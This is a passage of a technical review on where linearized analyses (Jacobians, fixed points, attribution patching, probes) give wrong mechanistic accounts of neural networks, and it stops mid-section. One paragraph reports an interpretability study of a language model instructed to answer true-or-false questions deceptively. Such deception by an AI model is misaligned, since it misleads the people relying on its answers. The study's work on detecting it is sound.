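# Where linearized analyses of neural networks give the wrong mechanistic story

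## What a linearized analysis is and how it can mislead

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns one list of numbers, such as a coded sentence, into another, such as a score for every possible next word. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic (the weights), and nobody writes down what the resulting steps are for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal parts produce a behavior, and how. One of their oldest shortcuts is linearization, which replaces the network near one chosen state, called the base point, with the straight-line approximation that matches its slope there.

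Linearized analyses are attractive because linear systems are simple to solve, effects in them add together, and a computer can find the slopes for every part of a network in about the time it takes to run the network twice. But the network itself is nonlinear, so an explanation that holds for the linear approximation may be false of the network.

Learning theorists also use "linearized" in other senses. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that are linear in their weights, which makes training easier to study, and networks with no nonlinear parts. Here, the term means approximating the values that pass through an ordinary nonlinear network after training, with its weights fixed.

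### The parts of a network

A layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a curve called the activation function. The resulting numbers are the network's activations. Without these curves, adding layers would be pointless, because a stack of weighted sums reduces to a single weighted sum, as Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2026) note in *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating*.

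The logistic function, σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^−g), is one such curve. It rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape and is nearly flat at both ends. A unit on a flat end is saturated, meaning its output barely changes when its input changes. Another common curve, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its slope is exactly zero on the negative side.

Gating, in which one signal multiplies another and so controls whether it passes, occurs throughout neural networks. Sabih and colleagues show that the standard activation functions can be rewritten, exactly or nearly, as gates. For example, the SiLU function, x·σ(x), multiplies its input x by a gate, σ(x), computed from the same input.

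Recurrent networks apply the same layer to each new input, together with their state from the previous step. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, instead send text through a stack of different layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

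Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head gives each available token a score. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which produces positive weights that sum to 1. The head mixes the tokens' vectors in those proportions. With two tokens at scores 6 and 0, the weights are 0.9975 and 0.0025. Raising the 6 to 7 increases the larger weight only to 0.9991, so a softmax saturates much as a logistic unit does. With two tokens, it is the logistic function applied to the difference in scores. Elhage and colleagues base their analysis on the fact that a head is linear once its attention weights are fixed. However, the weights depend on the residual stream, so every head also acts as a gate.

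Normalization divides an activation vector by its size before the next layer uses it. In the version given in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), the size is the root mean square of the entries, and learned multipliers then rescale the result. If the multipliers are all 1, the vector (3, 4), whose size is 3.54, becomes (0.85, 1.13), and so does the vector (6, 8).

### Slopes, fixed points and eigenvalues

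The slope of a function of one variable measures how much the output changes per unit of a very small change in the input. A network has many inputs and outputs, so its slopes form a table, called the Jacobian, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each row is the gradient of that output. Every entry depends on the base point, so the table changes from one state to another.

*Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012), a paper on reverse-engineering recurrent networks, gives two conditions for trusting a linearized analysis. The change that the Jacobian accounts for has to be larger than the change due to curvature, which grows with the square of the step, and larger than any motion the network already has at the base point. The second condition explains why fixed points, the states that a recurrent network's update leaves unchanged, are popular base points. A fixed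 point has no such motion, so a small enough neighborhood where the linear approximation holds should always exist, but how small is an open question in each case.

The simplest recurrent network has one number for its state and the update h → wh. Zero is a fixed point. If w = 0.5, a state of 1 becomes 0.5, then 0.25, and after ten steps it is below 0.001. If w = 0.99, the state is still 0.90 after ten steps and 0.37 after a hundred. At w = 1 nothing decays, and every value of h is a fixed point. At w = 1.01 the state grows without limit. A value of w just below 1 therefore means slow decay, and so a long memory. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) converts w into a time constant, τ = 1/|log|w||, which is the number of steps in which a disturbance shrinks to about 37% of its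 size. The time constant is 1.4 steps for w = 0.5 and about 100 for w = 0.99.

With many units, a matrix takes the place of w. Multiplying by the matrix changes the direction of most vectors, but it only stretches or shrinks its eigenvectors. The factor for each eigenvector is its eigenvalue, which plays the role of w above. If one eigenvalue of the Jacobian is 1 and the rest are well below 1, the network may have a line attractor, a line of stable fixed points along which it can store a continuous value. The eigenvalues alone don't establish this, because the Jacobian describes the network only near its base point.

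### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a network's activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that when a probe fails, the property may still be present in a form that no linear classifier recovers well. A steering vector is a vector added to the activations to change the network's behavior. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes how researchers have used directions found by probes for steering.

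Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two uses. Researchers can copy an activation from a run that shows a behavior into one that doesn't, to test whether the activation is enough to restore the behavior, or copy in the other direction, to test whether the behavior requires it. Both are finite interventions, in which the researcher changes an activation by a realistic amount and reruns the network.

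Rerunning the network for every component takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching instead estimates all the results at once by multiplying the gradient by the change in activation. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), this takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is a linearization around the unpatched activation.

### A gate worked through

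Suppose a unit's output is y = x·σ(g), with x = 3 and g = −6. The gate value σ(−6) is 0.0025, so the gate is almost closed and y is 0.0074. The slope of y with respect to g is x·σ(g)·(1 − σ(g)), which is also about 0.0074. If g rises to +6, the linear estimate of the change in y is this slope times the step of 12, or 0.089. The true change is 2.985, about 34 times the estimate, because σ(6) is 0.9975 and y rises to 2.993.

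| g raised from −6 to | Slope times step | True change in y |
|---|---|---|
| −5.9 | 0.00074 | 0.00078 |
| −5 | 0.0074 | 0.0127 |
| −3 | 0.022 | 0.135 |
| 0 | 0.044 | 1.493 |
| +3 | 0.067 | 2.850 |
| +6 | 0.089 | 2.985 |

The slope is calculated correctly, and for a change of 0.1 it is off by only about 5%. But using it to predict the effect of opening the gate gives the wrong answer, and adding a term for curvature at the same base point does not fix the estimate.

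The error can also make the wrong component look most important. Suppose that a second unit, z, feeds the same output, so that y = x·σ(g) + 0.1·z, and that between two inputs g goes from −6 to +6 while z rises by 1. Multiplying each slope by the corresponding change gives 0.100 for z and 0.089 for the gate, so a researcher who ranked components this way would conclude that z was the main cause. The true contributions are 0.100 for z and 2.985 for the gate.

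### How a slope misleads

**The base point lies where the network is flat.** The gate has this problem, but it can also occur without multiplication. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the one-variable example 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. A method that uses only that slope would rate x as nearly irrelevant, although x produced the entire output. On the inactive side of a ReLU, the slope is zero, so no rescaling can correct the estimate.

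**The step is too large for the slope.** A steep base point can cause the opposite error, an overestimate. At g = 0 the gate is half open and the slope in g is at its highest, 0.75. The linear estimate is therefore that raising g to +6 adds 4.5 to y, but y rises by only 1.49. The sign of the error depends on where the researcher takes the slope, so a linear analysis may exaggerate a component's effect as easily as hide it. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) bounds this error for smooth functions by showing that the part due to curvature, per unit of step, grows at most in proportion to the step. Shrinking the step doesn't fully solve the problem when the slope has to be estimated from measured changes, because dividing by a tiny step magnifies any measurement error in the difference.

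**The slope is an average over contexts.** Suppose the gate is at +6 in half of all contexts and at −6 in the rest. The slope of y in x is then 0.9975 or 0.0025, and the average is 0.5, which is not the slope in any context. Some methods average deliberately. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a way of turning activations into words, which averages Jacobians over a thousand prompts to separate what an activation generally disposes a model to say from its use in a particular prompt. That goal is reasonable, but the average doesn't show which contexts have the gate open, and a claim about one context needs that information. *REVEAL* (2026) also points out that averaging Jacobians of the residual stream is different from averaging effects on the output scores, because the slope of the final normalization changes with context.

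**The analysis holds constant a term that changes with the input.** Researchers often freeze a nonlinear part of a network at its current value to make the rest linear. Freezing the gate at 0.0025 makes y exactly proportional to x and removes its dependence on g. Similarly, treating the size of the vector (3, 4) as a constant 3.54 during normalization implies that doubling the vector doubles the output, but the true output doesn't change. This failure is worse than the others in one respect, because a slope computed with such a term frozen can be wrong for changes of any size, while a slope taken on a flat region is at least correct for very small changes.

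### Errors that need no nonlinearity

Some mistaken stories would survive even if the network were perfectly linear, and it would be unfair to charge them to linearization.

Eigenvalues alone do not determine what a linear system does. For example, a network of two units in which a becomes 0.9a and b becomes 0.5b at every step has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. Adding a connection from b to a, so that a becomes 0.9a + 5b, leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. If both networks start at a = 0 and b = 1, activity in the first fades as b halves at each step, while a in the second rises to 5, then 7, then 7.55 before declining. Anyone who looked only at the eigenvalues would call both networks quickly fading systems with a little memory, and would miss that the second amplifies its initial activity.

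The added connection has tilted the eigenvectors so that they are no longer at right angles, which makes the matrix non-normal. Non-normality is necessary for a temporary surge but does not guarantee one. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (Bondanelli and Ostojic, 2018) shows that in a continuous-time linear network, some input produces a surge if and only if the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix's symmetric part (the average of the matrix and its transpose) exceeds 1. In large networks with random connections, when the overall connection strength is between about 0.71 and 1, every disturbance eventually dies out but some grow first.

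Conversely, *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports trained networks that solve the same task with different sets of eigenvalues. It also finds at least some non-normality in all of them after training, even those that started with none. In all these cases the full matrix gives the right answer, and the mistake comes from summarizing it by its eigenvalues.

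The other error concerns probes, which can perfectly read a property that plays no part in the network's output. If the gated unit above had a spare copy of g that fed into nothing, a probe on the copy would recover g exactly, but overwriting the copy would leave y unchanged. This happens in trained networks too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when the experimenters had assigned it as random noise unrelated to the network's task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists the gap between what a probe finds and what the original model uses as one of the method's main limitations. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still urged care about what the presence of information in a network can establish on its own.

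Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the output in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, when it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of more specific features, and ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with a truth probe and once by the gradient of the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Deleting 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. On statements held back from the ranking, the difference was smaller, with 12% flipped by deleting shared features and 8.5% by deleting probe-only features,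 so the probe-only features also had some effect. The gradient that helped identify the more influential features is itself a linear tool.

A model can also use information that probes can barely decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models trained to count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions changed the predicted count, although probes could barely decode the count there. In the final layers, probes decoded the count well from the same positions, but patching them had no effect.

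### When a mechanistic story is wrong

A mechanistic story is wrong if it mispredicts the effects of finite interventions or names the wrong component as the cause. Showing that a curve departs from its tangent is not enough to prove a story wrong, since every curve does, and a story about small changes may still be sound for small changes. The story should be judged at the size of change it is supposed to explain. Erramilli similarly asks that any estimate used to guide an intervention predict the results of interventions left out of the fitting, at the scale where someone will use it.

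Some failures of this test are easy to correct. In one of Erramilli's experiments, attribution patching accounted for 82% of the variation in held-out results at the larger intervention size tried. Multiplying every estimate by one fitted number raised that to 96%, so the linear estimates had the relative importance of the components roughly right but the overall scale wrong. No single number corrects both the gate and its neighbor z, because the gate's estimate needs multiplying by 34 and z's by 1. The gate's multiplier also changes with the step, and is about 6 for the move from −6 to −3.

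Finite interventions can mislead because they can push activations outside the range that the network produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that this can activate pathways that are inactive in normal use. A researcher could then reject a correct explanation, or accept a wrong one, because of behavior that no real input would cause. Patching in values from real inputs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since a value that is ordinary in one run can be very unusual in combination with the activations of another. The paper offers no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless, so an intervention's result is most reliable when the patched state resembles one that the network reaches on its own.

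## Memory held by saturated units and gates in recurrent networks, from 1994

In the linear network h → wh, a long memory requires a w very close to 1. A nonlinear network can also hold a memory by keeping a unit on a flat part of its activation function, to which it returns after every disturbance. The slope there is small, which in a linear network would make the memory fade almost at once.

### One bit in one unit

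Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, set three requirements for a network that learns to store information. The network must be able to hold the information for any length of time, irrelevant inputs must not erase it, and training must be able to find suitable weights. Their test case was a single unit that feeds its output back to itself. At each step its state h becomes tanh(wh + u), where w is the feedback weight and u is the new input. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

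With w = 2 and no input, the update is h → tanh(2h), which has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.957. The slope is 2 at 0, so nearby states move away from it, and about 0.17 at the outer two, so nearby states move toward them. Every positive state ends up at +0.957 and every negative one at −0.957, so the sign of h stores one bit. A state knocked from 0.957 down to 0.3 recovers to 0.95 in four steps, passing through 0.54, 0.79 and 0.92.

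Bengio and colleagues point out that inputs below a critical size cannot change the sign of the state, however long they last. For w = 2 the critical size is 0.53. A constant input of −0.5 lowers the state to about 0.80 and holds it there, while one of −0.6 flips its sign on the twelfth step. A linear unit with w = 1 can also hold a value forever, but it keeps every disturbance as well, so noise builds up. The saturating unit's resistance to noise therefore depends on its nonlinearity.

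The slope of 0.17 describes how fast a small disturbance around +0.957 dies out, not how fast the memory decays. The time constant calculated from it is 0.56 of a step, yet the bit lasts indefinitely. Whether the bit survives depends on how large a push would carry the state past 0, which can't be determined from this slope. Slopes taken at all three fixed points can still help to explain the unit, since two stable states with an unstable one between them make a two-way switch.

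The small slope also makes such memories hard to learn. By the chain rule, the effect of a small early change on a later state is scaled by the product of the slopes at the steps in between. Over ten steps with a slope of 0.17, that product is about 0.00000002. The contraction that removes noise therefore also removes the gradient that training needs. Suppose the unit starts at 0, receives one input of +1 and then runs for twenty steps without input. Changing that input to −1 moves the final state from +0.957 to −0.957, but a linear estimate from the gradient at +1 gives a change of less than a trillionth.

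Bengio and colleagues prove a general version for networks of any size. As long as the state stays where the update contracts toward a stable state, bounded noise cannot dislodge it, and the gradient with respect to earlier states shrinks to zero. Where the update expands, gradients survive, but small errors grow and can push the network into the wrong state. They also tried to train a single unit to latch by adjusting only its first few inputs, and success became rarer as the sequences got longer. They concluded that following the gradient becomes less and less efficient as the time to bridge increases, but not that training is impossible.

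### Gates that hold, count and reset

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), from 2014, store information with gates. An LSTM keeps a cell value c and performs four operations at each step:

1. It computes a forget gate f, an input gate i and an output gate o. Each is a logistic function of the current input and the previous output.
2. It computes a candidate value between −1 and 1 from the same information, using tanh.
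3. It replaces c with f·c + i·candidate.
4. It outputs o·tanh(c).

A GRU has no separate cell. Its reset gate r scales the old state h before it enters the candidate. Its update gate z then mixes the old state with the candidate, so h becomes z·h + (1 − z)·candidate.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that saturated gates turn an LSTM cell into a counter. The cell holds its value when the forget gate f is 1 and the input gate i is 0. It counts up or down by one when both gates are 1 and the candidate is +1 or −1, and it resets to zero when both gates are 0. Each setting lies at the flat end of an activation curve, so training can reach and maintain it fairly easily.

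A GRU can't count this way because its new state is an average of the old state and a number between −1 and 1, so the state never leaves that range. It could represent a count within that range by keeping its gates at exact intermediate values, but those values are hard to find and hold in training, and finite precision would still limit how high it could count.

Weiss and colleagues trained small LSTM and GRU networks to recognize strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, with up to 100 of each. The LSTM was reliable up to 256 of each, and a plot of its activations showed units counting up and then down. The GRU began to accept strings with one extra b at 39 a's. On a test set of 1,000 strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%.

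The LSTM failed on long strings because its gates were not completely saturated. If each a adds 0.99 and each b subtracts 0.98, the counter stands at 1 instead of 0 after 100 of each. This matches the trained network's error, which was to reject the correct string and accept one with an extra b.

A linearized analysis of this counter would correctly show that the cell is a memory, but not what makes it count. While the forget gate is at 1, the direct slope from the old cell value to the new one is 1, as it should be for a memory that neither fades nor grows. But the slope with respect to the signals that control the saturated gates is close to 0, even though a large enough change in those signals would stop the counting.

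The counter and the latching unit are both saturated, but the counter's memory slope is near 1 and the latching unit's is near 0. The latching unit's memory passes through the saturated tanh, whose output barely changes with its input. The counter's memory passes through the cell, where a forget gate saturated at 1 multiplies the stored value by 1, so saturation only makes the gate insensitive to its own inputs.

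### Where the Jacobian describes gating correctly

The eigenvalues of a gated network's Jacobian can still be informative. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, calculated them for large networks with random, untrained weights. Making the GRU's update gate more like a switch moves many eigenvalues close to 1, so the corresponding disturbances fade slowly. In the limit of a perfect switch, a fraction of the eigenvalues equal exactly 1. The LSTM's forget gate has a similar effect. The GRU's reset gate instead controls the size of the largest eigenvalue, and so whether small disturbances grow. The predicted boundaries of the eigenvalues closely matched simulations.

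The update gate slows the unit without moving its fixed points, because mixing the candidate with the old state changes nothing when the two are equal. Adding a constant update gate to the latching unit gives h → z·h + (1 − z)·tanh(2h), which still has fixed points at 0 and ±0.957. The slope, or eigenvalue, at the outer two is z + (1 − z)·0.17. As z rises from 0 to 0.99, the slope rises from 0.17 to 0.992 and the time constant from 0.56 steps to about 120. The bit lasts indefinitely in both cases. The gate changes how fast the unit recovers from a disturbance, which the eigenvalue describes accurately, and how long an opposing input must last to flip the bit.

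Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, extended the analysis to a continuous-time network and tested whether its slow directions store anything. They simulated a network with nearly switch-like update gates and applied an input for ten time units, where one unit is the natural response time of a neuron. An input along a slow eigenvector left a trace long after it ended, while an input in another direction soon faded. This finite intervention supports the mechanism that the eigenvalues suggested. The memory was long but not permanent, because the state around which they linearized the network was slightly unstable.

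### Chaos beside a stable fixed point

Fixed-point analysis of the same network can also miss chaos, a mode of activity in which tiny differences between two states grow exponentially. Earlier work on random networks without gates had tied the onset of chaos to a sudden proliferation of unstable fixed points. Can and colleagues described the two as coinciding in the GRU too, although they had analyzed only the fixed points. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that the two need not coincide in gated networks.

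Their network has an output gate, which multiplies the signal that each unit sends to the others. Without biases, the silent state, in which all activity is zero, is stable whenever the gain of the activation function is below 2. If the gain is just under 2 and the output gate becomes more switch-like, the silent state remains stable throughout, but other activity can appear. When the gate's sharpness passes about 2.83, unstable fixed points appear in numbers that grow exponentially with the size of the network, though activity still dies away after a short transient. Chaotic activity appears abruptly when the sharpness passes about 3.46. In a finite network the chaos eventually collapses into silence, but this takes longer in larger networks.

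A researcher who examined only the eigenvalues at the silent state would wrongly conclude that the network always goes quiet. Those eigenvalues don't depend on the sharpness of the output gate. When activity is zero, every output gate sits at exactly one half, however sharp it is, and small changes in the gate have no effect because they multiply that zero. The gate affects the network only once activity is large enough to move it, so gating causes the linearized analysis to fail. One practical consequence is that, near the transition, a constant input can push a quiet network into chaos, whereas input usually calms random networks without gates.

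Krishnamurthy and colleagues detected the chaos with Lyapunov exponents, the long-run average rates at which tiny disturbances grow or shrink along the network's path. The largest exponent jumps from negative to positive at the transition. This method still linearizes the network, but around its moving state instead of a fixed point, so it works once the network is on a chaotic path. The exact thresholds hold for a network whose update gate is constant, and the researchers argue the result should extend to moderately sensitive update gates.

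### Noise that becomes part of the computation

Researchers who use recurrent networks as models of the brain often add random noise during training. Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, found that whether a network does at least as well without the noise depends on where the noise enters. They trained networks to compute a function such as sin(x), hold the answer and report it. They added noise inside the activation function, to the weighted sum of inputs, in some networks and outside it, to the activation function's output, in others.

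The networks with noise outside did best when tested without noise. Those with noise inside did best with roughly as much noise as in training, unless the training noise was very low. Without noise, their answers were less variable but systematically wrong. The same preference for some noise appeared in networks trained to steer through a maze, perform six tasks from cognitive neuroscience, or track their position from speed and heading, and in an ordinary network without recurrence. For the six tasks and position tracking, the best level was somewhat below the training level.

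The explanation is that noise raises the average output of ReLU units near the edge of saturation. If a unit's weighted sum is 0 before noise of standard deviation 0.1 is added, the ReLU passes the positive noise and blocks the negative, which raises the unit's average output from 0 to 0.04. At an input of 0.3, far from the boundary, the same noise changes the average output by less than 0.0001. Training adjusts the rest of the network to the extra 0.04, and that adjustment remains when the noise is removed.

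A Jacobian cannot predict this shift, because noise that averages zero still averages zero after a linear map. If a researcher turns the noise off before looking for fixed points, the search finds different states from the ones around which the network settled in training. Eckstein and Srinivasan computed the fixed points of their function-computing networks with and without the effect of the noise. The difference between the two sets, passed through the output weights, closely tracked the errors the networks made at each value of x when tested without noise.

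Noise inside the activation function could explain why training puts units near the boundary. When a single unit had to hold a constant value against both kinds of noise, the best solutions sat near saturation if the noise inside the function dominated, because the flat side blocks part of that noise. If the noise outside dominated, the best solutions stayed far from saturation, where the unit could still respond to errors and correct them. This held for both ReLU and tanh. Most of the tasks required the network to hold a steady output, and all the noise was Gaussian, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to networks that produce rhythms or face other kinds of noise.

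### One linear map for each pattern of active units

Unlike smooth activation functions, a ReLU is exactly linear on each side of zero, so a linear description of the whole network is exact as long as no unit switches between active and inactive. The difficulty is that a network can have many different patterns of active units, each with its own linear description.

*AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of very small trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how quickly this becomes a problem. One family consists of recurrent ReLU networks that report the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest has 2 units and 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. Its possible inputs divide into six regions, and the difference between its two output scores is linear in each. In four regions, the signs and relative sizes of the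 coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients on the two numbers are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the numbers are almost identical. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

The next network has 4 units and 32 parameters and reads three numbers. ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, but considers this network more or less understood. A third network, with 16 units and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions to check one by one, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. The researchers found that some units keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest with one position left out, but they could not use this to estimate accurately how often the network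 is right. So even a network with 432 parameters can be exactly linear within each region and still be hard to understand as a whole.

Martin Keane, commenting on the *AlgZoo* post, made progress on the third network by looking only at the patterns of active units that occur. Setting every input except the two largest to zero raised the network's accuracy to 100% and simplified the patterns. Keane recorded which units were active at each step, deleted the inactive ones from that step's weight matrix, and multiplied the resulting matrices together. The product is a single linear map for the rest of the sequence, to which ordinary eigenvalue analysis applies.

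Each pair of positions for the two largest numbers has its own map. The map's largest eigenvalue has a size between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number comes first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when the second-largest comes first, so no single set of eigenvalues could describe both cases. The nonlinearity contributes mainly by determining which map applies, since Keane found that units cross the ReLU boundary fairly rarely as the positions and sizes of the two numbers vary. The method requires running the network to obtain the patterns, whereas a full explanation in ARC's sense would have to derive the network's accuracy from its weights.

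Brenner and Koppe (2026), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, built networks with only a few nonlinear units. A network with P ReLU units and the rest linear has at most 2^P patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, each with its own linear dynamics. They increased P from zero to see how many nonlinear units each task needed.

| Task | With no ReLU units | With ReLU units |
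|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a film review is positive | About as accurate as with 100 | No significant gain |
| Repeat eight symbols after 200 steps | Above chance but unreliable | One unit often gives perfect recall |
| Add two marked numbers in a long stream | Provably impossible | One unit cuts the error by orders of magnitude |
| Apply a rule given earlier to a stimulus | No better than chance | One unit gives near-perfect accuracy |
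| Translate commands into sequences of actions | 20–30% correct | Over 99.9% correct with 32 units each for reading and writing |

The role of the nonlinear units is clearest in the addition task. In a network with two ReLU units, the state drifts along a straight path for nearly the whole sequence and crosses into another region only when a marked number arrives. The ReLU units act as a gate that admits the marked numbers, and the linear part stores the running total. A Jacobian taken at a step without a marked number describes the storage correctly but doesn't capture the gate. The network for film reviews has no such gate, and one eigenvalue near 1 accounts for nearly everything it does.

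These results show how little nonlinearity is enough for a task, which may be much less than an ordinary network uses. When Brenner and Koppe made every unit nonlinear in the symbol-repeating task, performance got worse and the solutions spread over hundreds of patterns. A fully nonlinear network may not share a nearly linear network's simple solution to the same task, so researchers would have to test the simple explanation on the fully nonlinear network before applying it.

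## Line attractors read from eigenvalues, from 2013

Researchers often look for simple linear explanations of how nonlinear recurrent networks work. The standard method is fixed-point analysis, which Sussillo and Barak published in *Neural Computation* in 2013. Researchers linearize a trained network at the states where activity stops or nearly stops, then infer the mechanism from the eigenvalues there. The method is best known for revealing line attractors, which neuroscientists also use to explain how brains add up evidence over time.

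### From a trained network to a set of time constants

For a network that updates in steps, let F(h) be the state that follows h when there is no input. The procedure is then:

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it passes through.
2. Starting from many of those states, adjust h, with the weights fixed, to make q = ½|F(h) − h|² as small as possible. This is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step, so it is zero only at a fixed point.
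3. Keep the points where q is zero to within numerical precision as fixed points, and those where it is merely small as slow points.
4. Calculate the Jacobian at each point, with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
5. Convert each eigenvalue into a time constant, and work out how the regions around the different points fit together.

Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, where F gives the velocity directly and q is ½|F(x)|². A direction in which perturbations neither grow nor decay then has a Jacobian eigenvalue of 0 instead of 1.

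The minimization finds saddles as well as stable fixed points, whereas running a network until it settles would find only the stable ones. A saddle attracts the state along most directions and repels it along a few. Saddles were important in a network of 1,000 units that Sussillo and Barak trained to store three bits, each set to +1 or −1 by a brief input pulse. Starting the minimization from 600 states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits, so this network stores discrete values much as the single latching unit does. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction. The last two, with four unstable directions each, had no obvious use.

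To test whether the network uses the saddles, they varied the size of a bit-flipping pulse from zero to normal. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to a saddle, until it crossed over to the new memory. This finite intervention supported the role they had inferred for the saddles from the eigenvalues.

The linear approximation sometimes worked far from the point where it was computed. A network of 200 units produced sine waves at 51 frequencies. For each frequency, the network's activity looped around a fixed point without coming near it, yet the eigenvalues at that point closely matched the frequency. To find out why, Sussillo and Barak compared terms of the approximation along all 51 loops and found that the linear term was always at least twice as large as the leading curvature term.

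### Slow points as base points

Sussillo and Barak also claimed that a slow point can be a valid base point even if there is no fixed point nearby. The linear approximation then holds only for disturbances large enough to outweigh the leftover motion but small enough that curvature does not matter. They argued that such points are worth studying because a trained network needs its memory to last only as long as the task. With noise, a very slow point may also be indistinguishable from a fixed one.

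The main example was a network of 100 units that reported the average of the last two input pulses, which requires storing two continuous values. The search found only two fixed points. The network stored these values on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. At each point, two eigenvalues were near 0 and the rest corresponded to fast decay. Drift along the sheet was negligible over a trial of about 30 seconds.

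They then replaced the network with linear systems, one for each of 2,000 slow points, and at every moment used the system for the point nearest the current state. This approximation stored a new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067. It was less accurate at moving the previous pulse into second place, with an error of 0.074. The linear account therefore worked fairly well without many fixed points, as long as the base point moved with the state.

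### How networks judge reviews

The strongest success of fixed-point analysis on a practical task came from Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who trained four types of recurrent network to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. They proposed that the networks keep a running balance of positive and negative words as a position on a line attractor. They derived four predictions, tested here on an LSTM that read Yelp reviews:

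| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The fixed points form a line in the direction that the output reads | About 500 approximate fixed points lay along a curve that matched the output weights |
| Without input, the state settles quickly and then stays put | From random starting states, motion almost stopped within a few steps |
| Positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions | They did, and neutral words had much smaller effects |
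| The network retains pushes along the line | The slowest eigenvector at each fixed point pointed along the line |

The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. The average review was 175 words long, so only a few directions could carry information from the beginning of a review to its end. The researchers found similar line attractors in nearly all the other networks and datasets, though one network without gates also had an unstable oscillation.

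The tests of the last two predictions used the Jacobians themselves, so they would share any error in the linearization. Over one step, the linear prediction from the nearest fixed point differed from the real LSTM's state by about 10% of the state's size. The linearization identified the memory correctly, but these errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM, so a linear network can do most of the task.

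A running balance also ignores word order. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that shuffling the words of each review lowered a GRU's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, so the network was also using word order to process phrases such as "not bad".

They first trained a network on a toy language in which "good" counts as +1 and "not" has no value of its own but reverses the value of the words after it. A linear account based on the line attractor adds the two words' effects and scores "not good" as +1, but the trained network correctly scored it as −1. "Not" pushes the network's state off the line to a place where the next word has a different effect, which is a form of gating.

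To find such words in the Yelp network, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the Jacobian with respect to the next input. Words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". Two directions accounted for 96% of the variation among the states these words produced, and the displacement they caused faded over 5 to 10 words. Earlier pictures of the network left out these directions because they showed only the two in which activity varied most. When the researchers removed the two new directions from the state at every step, the network lost its sensitivity to context but still added up positive and negative words.

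The researchers fixed this by letting the Jacobian for the next word vary in proportion to the state's displacement from the line. One such term reproduced 83% of the variation in the Jacobian, and three reproduced 98%. Adding terms of the same kind to a simple word-counting model raised its accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.57% to 95.63%, close to the GRU's 95.84%. Jacobians were still the right tool here, but the researchers had to take them at several base points and include a product between the state and the next word.

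### A feedforward chain mistaken for a line attractor

Researchers can calculate an artificial network's Jacobian from its weights, but to study a brain they usually record some of the neurons, fit a recurrent model to the recordings, and analyze the model. Nair and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to argue that a line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state.

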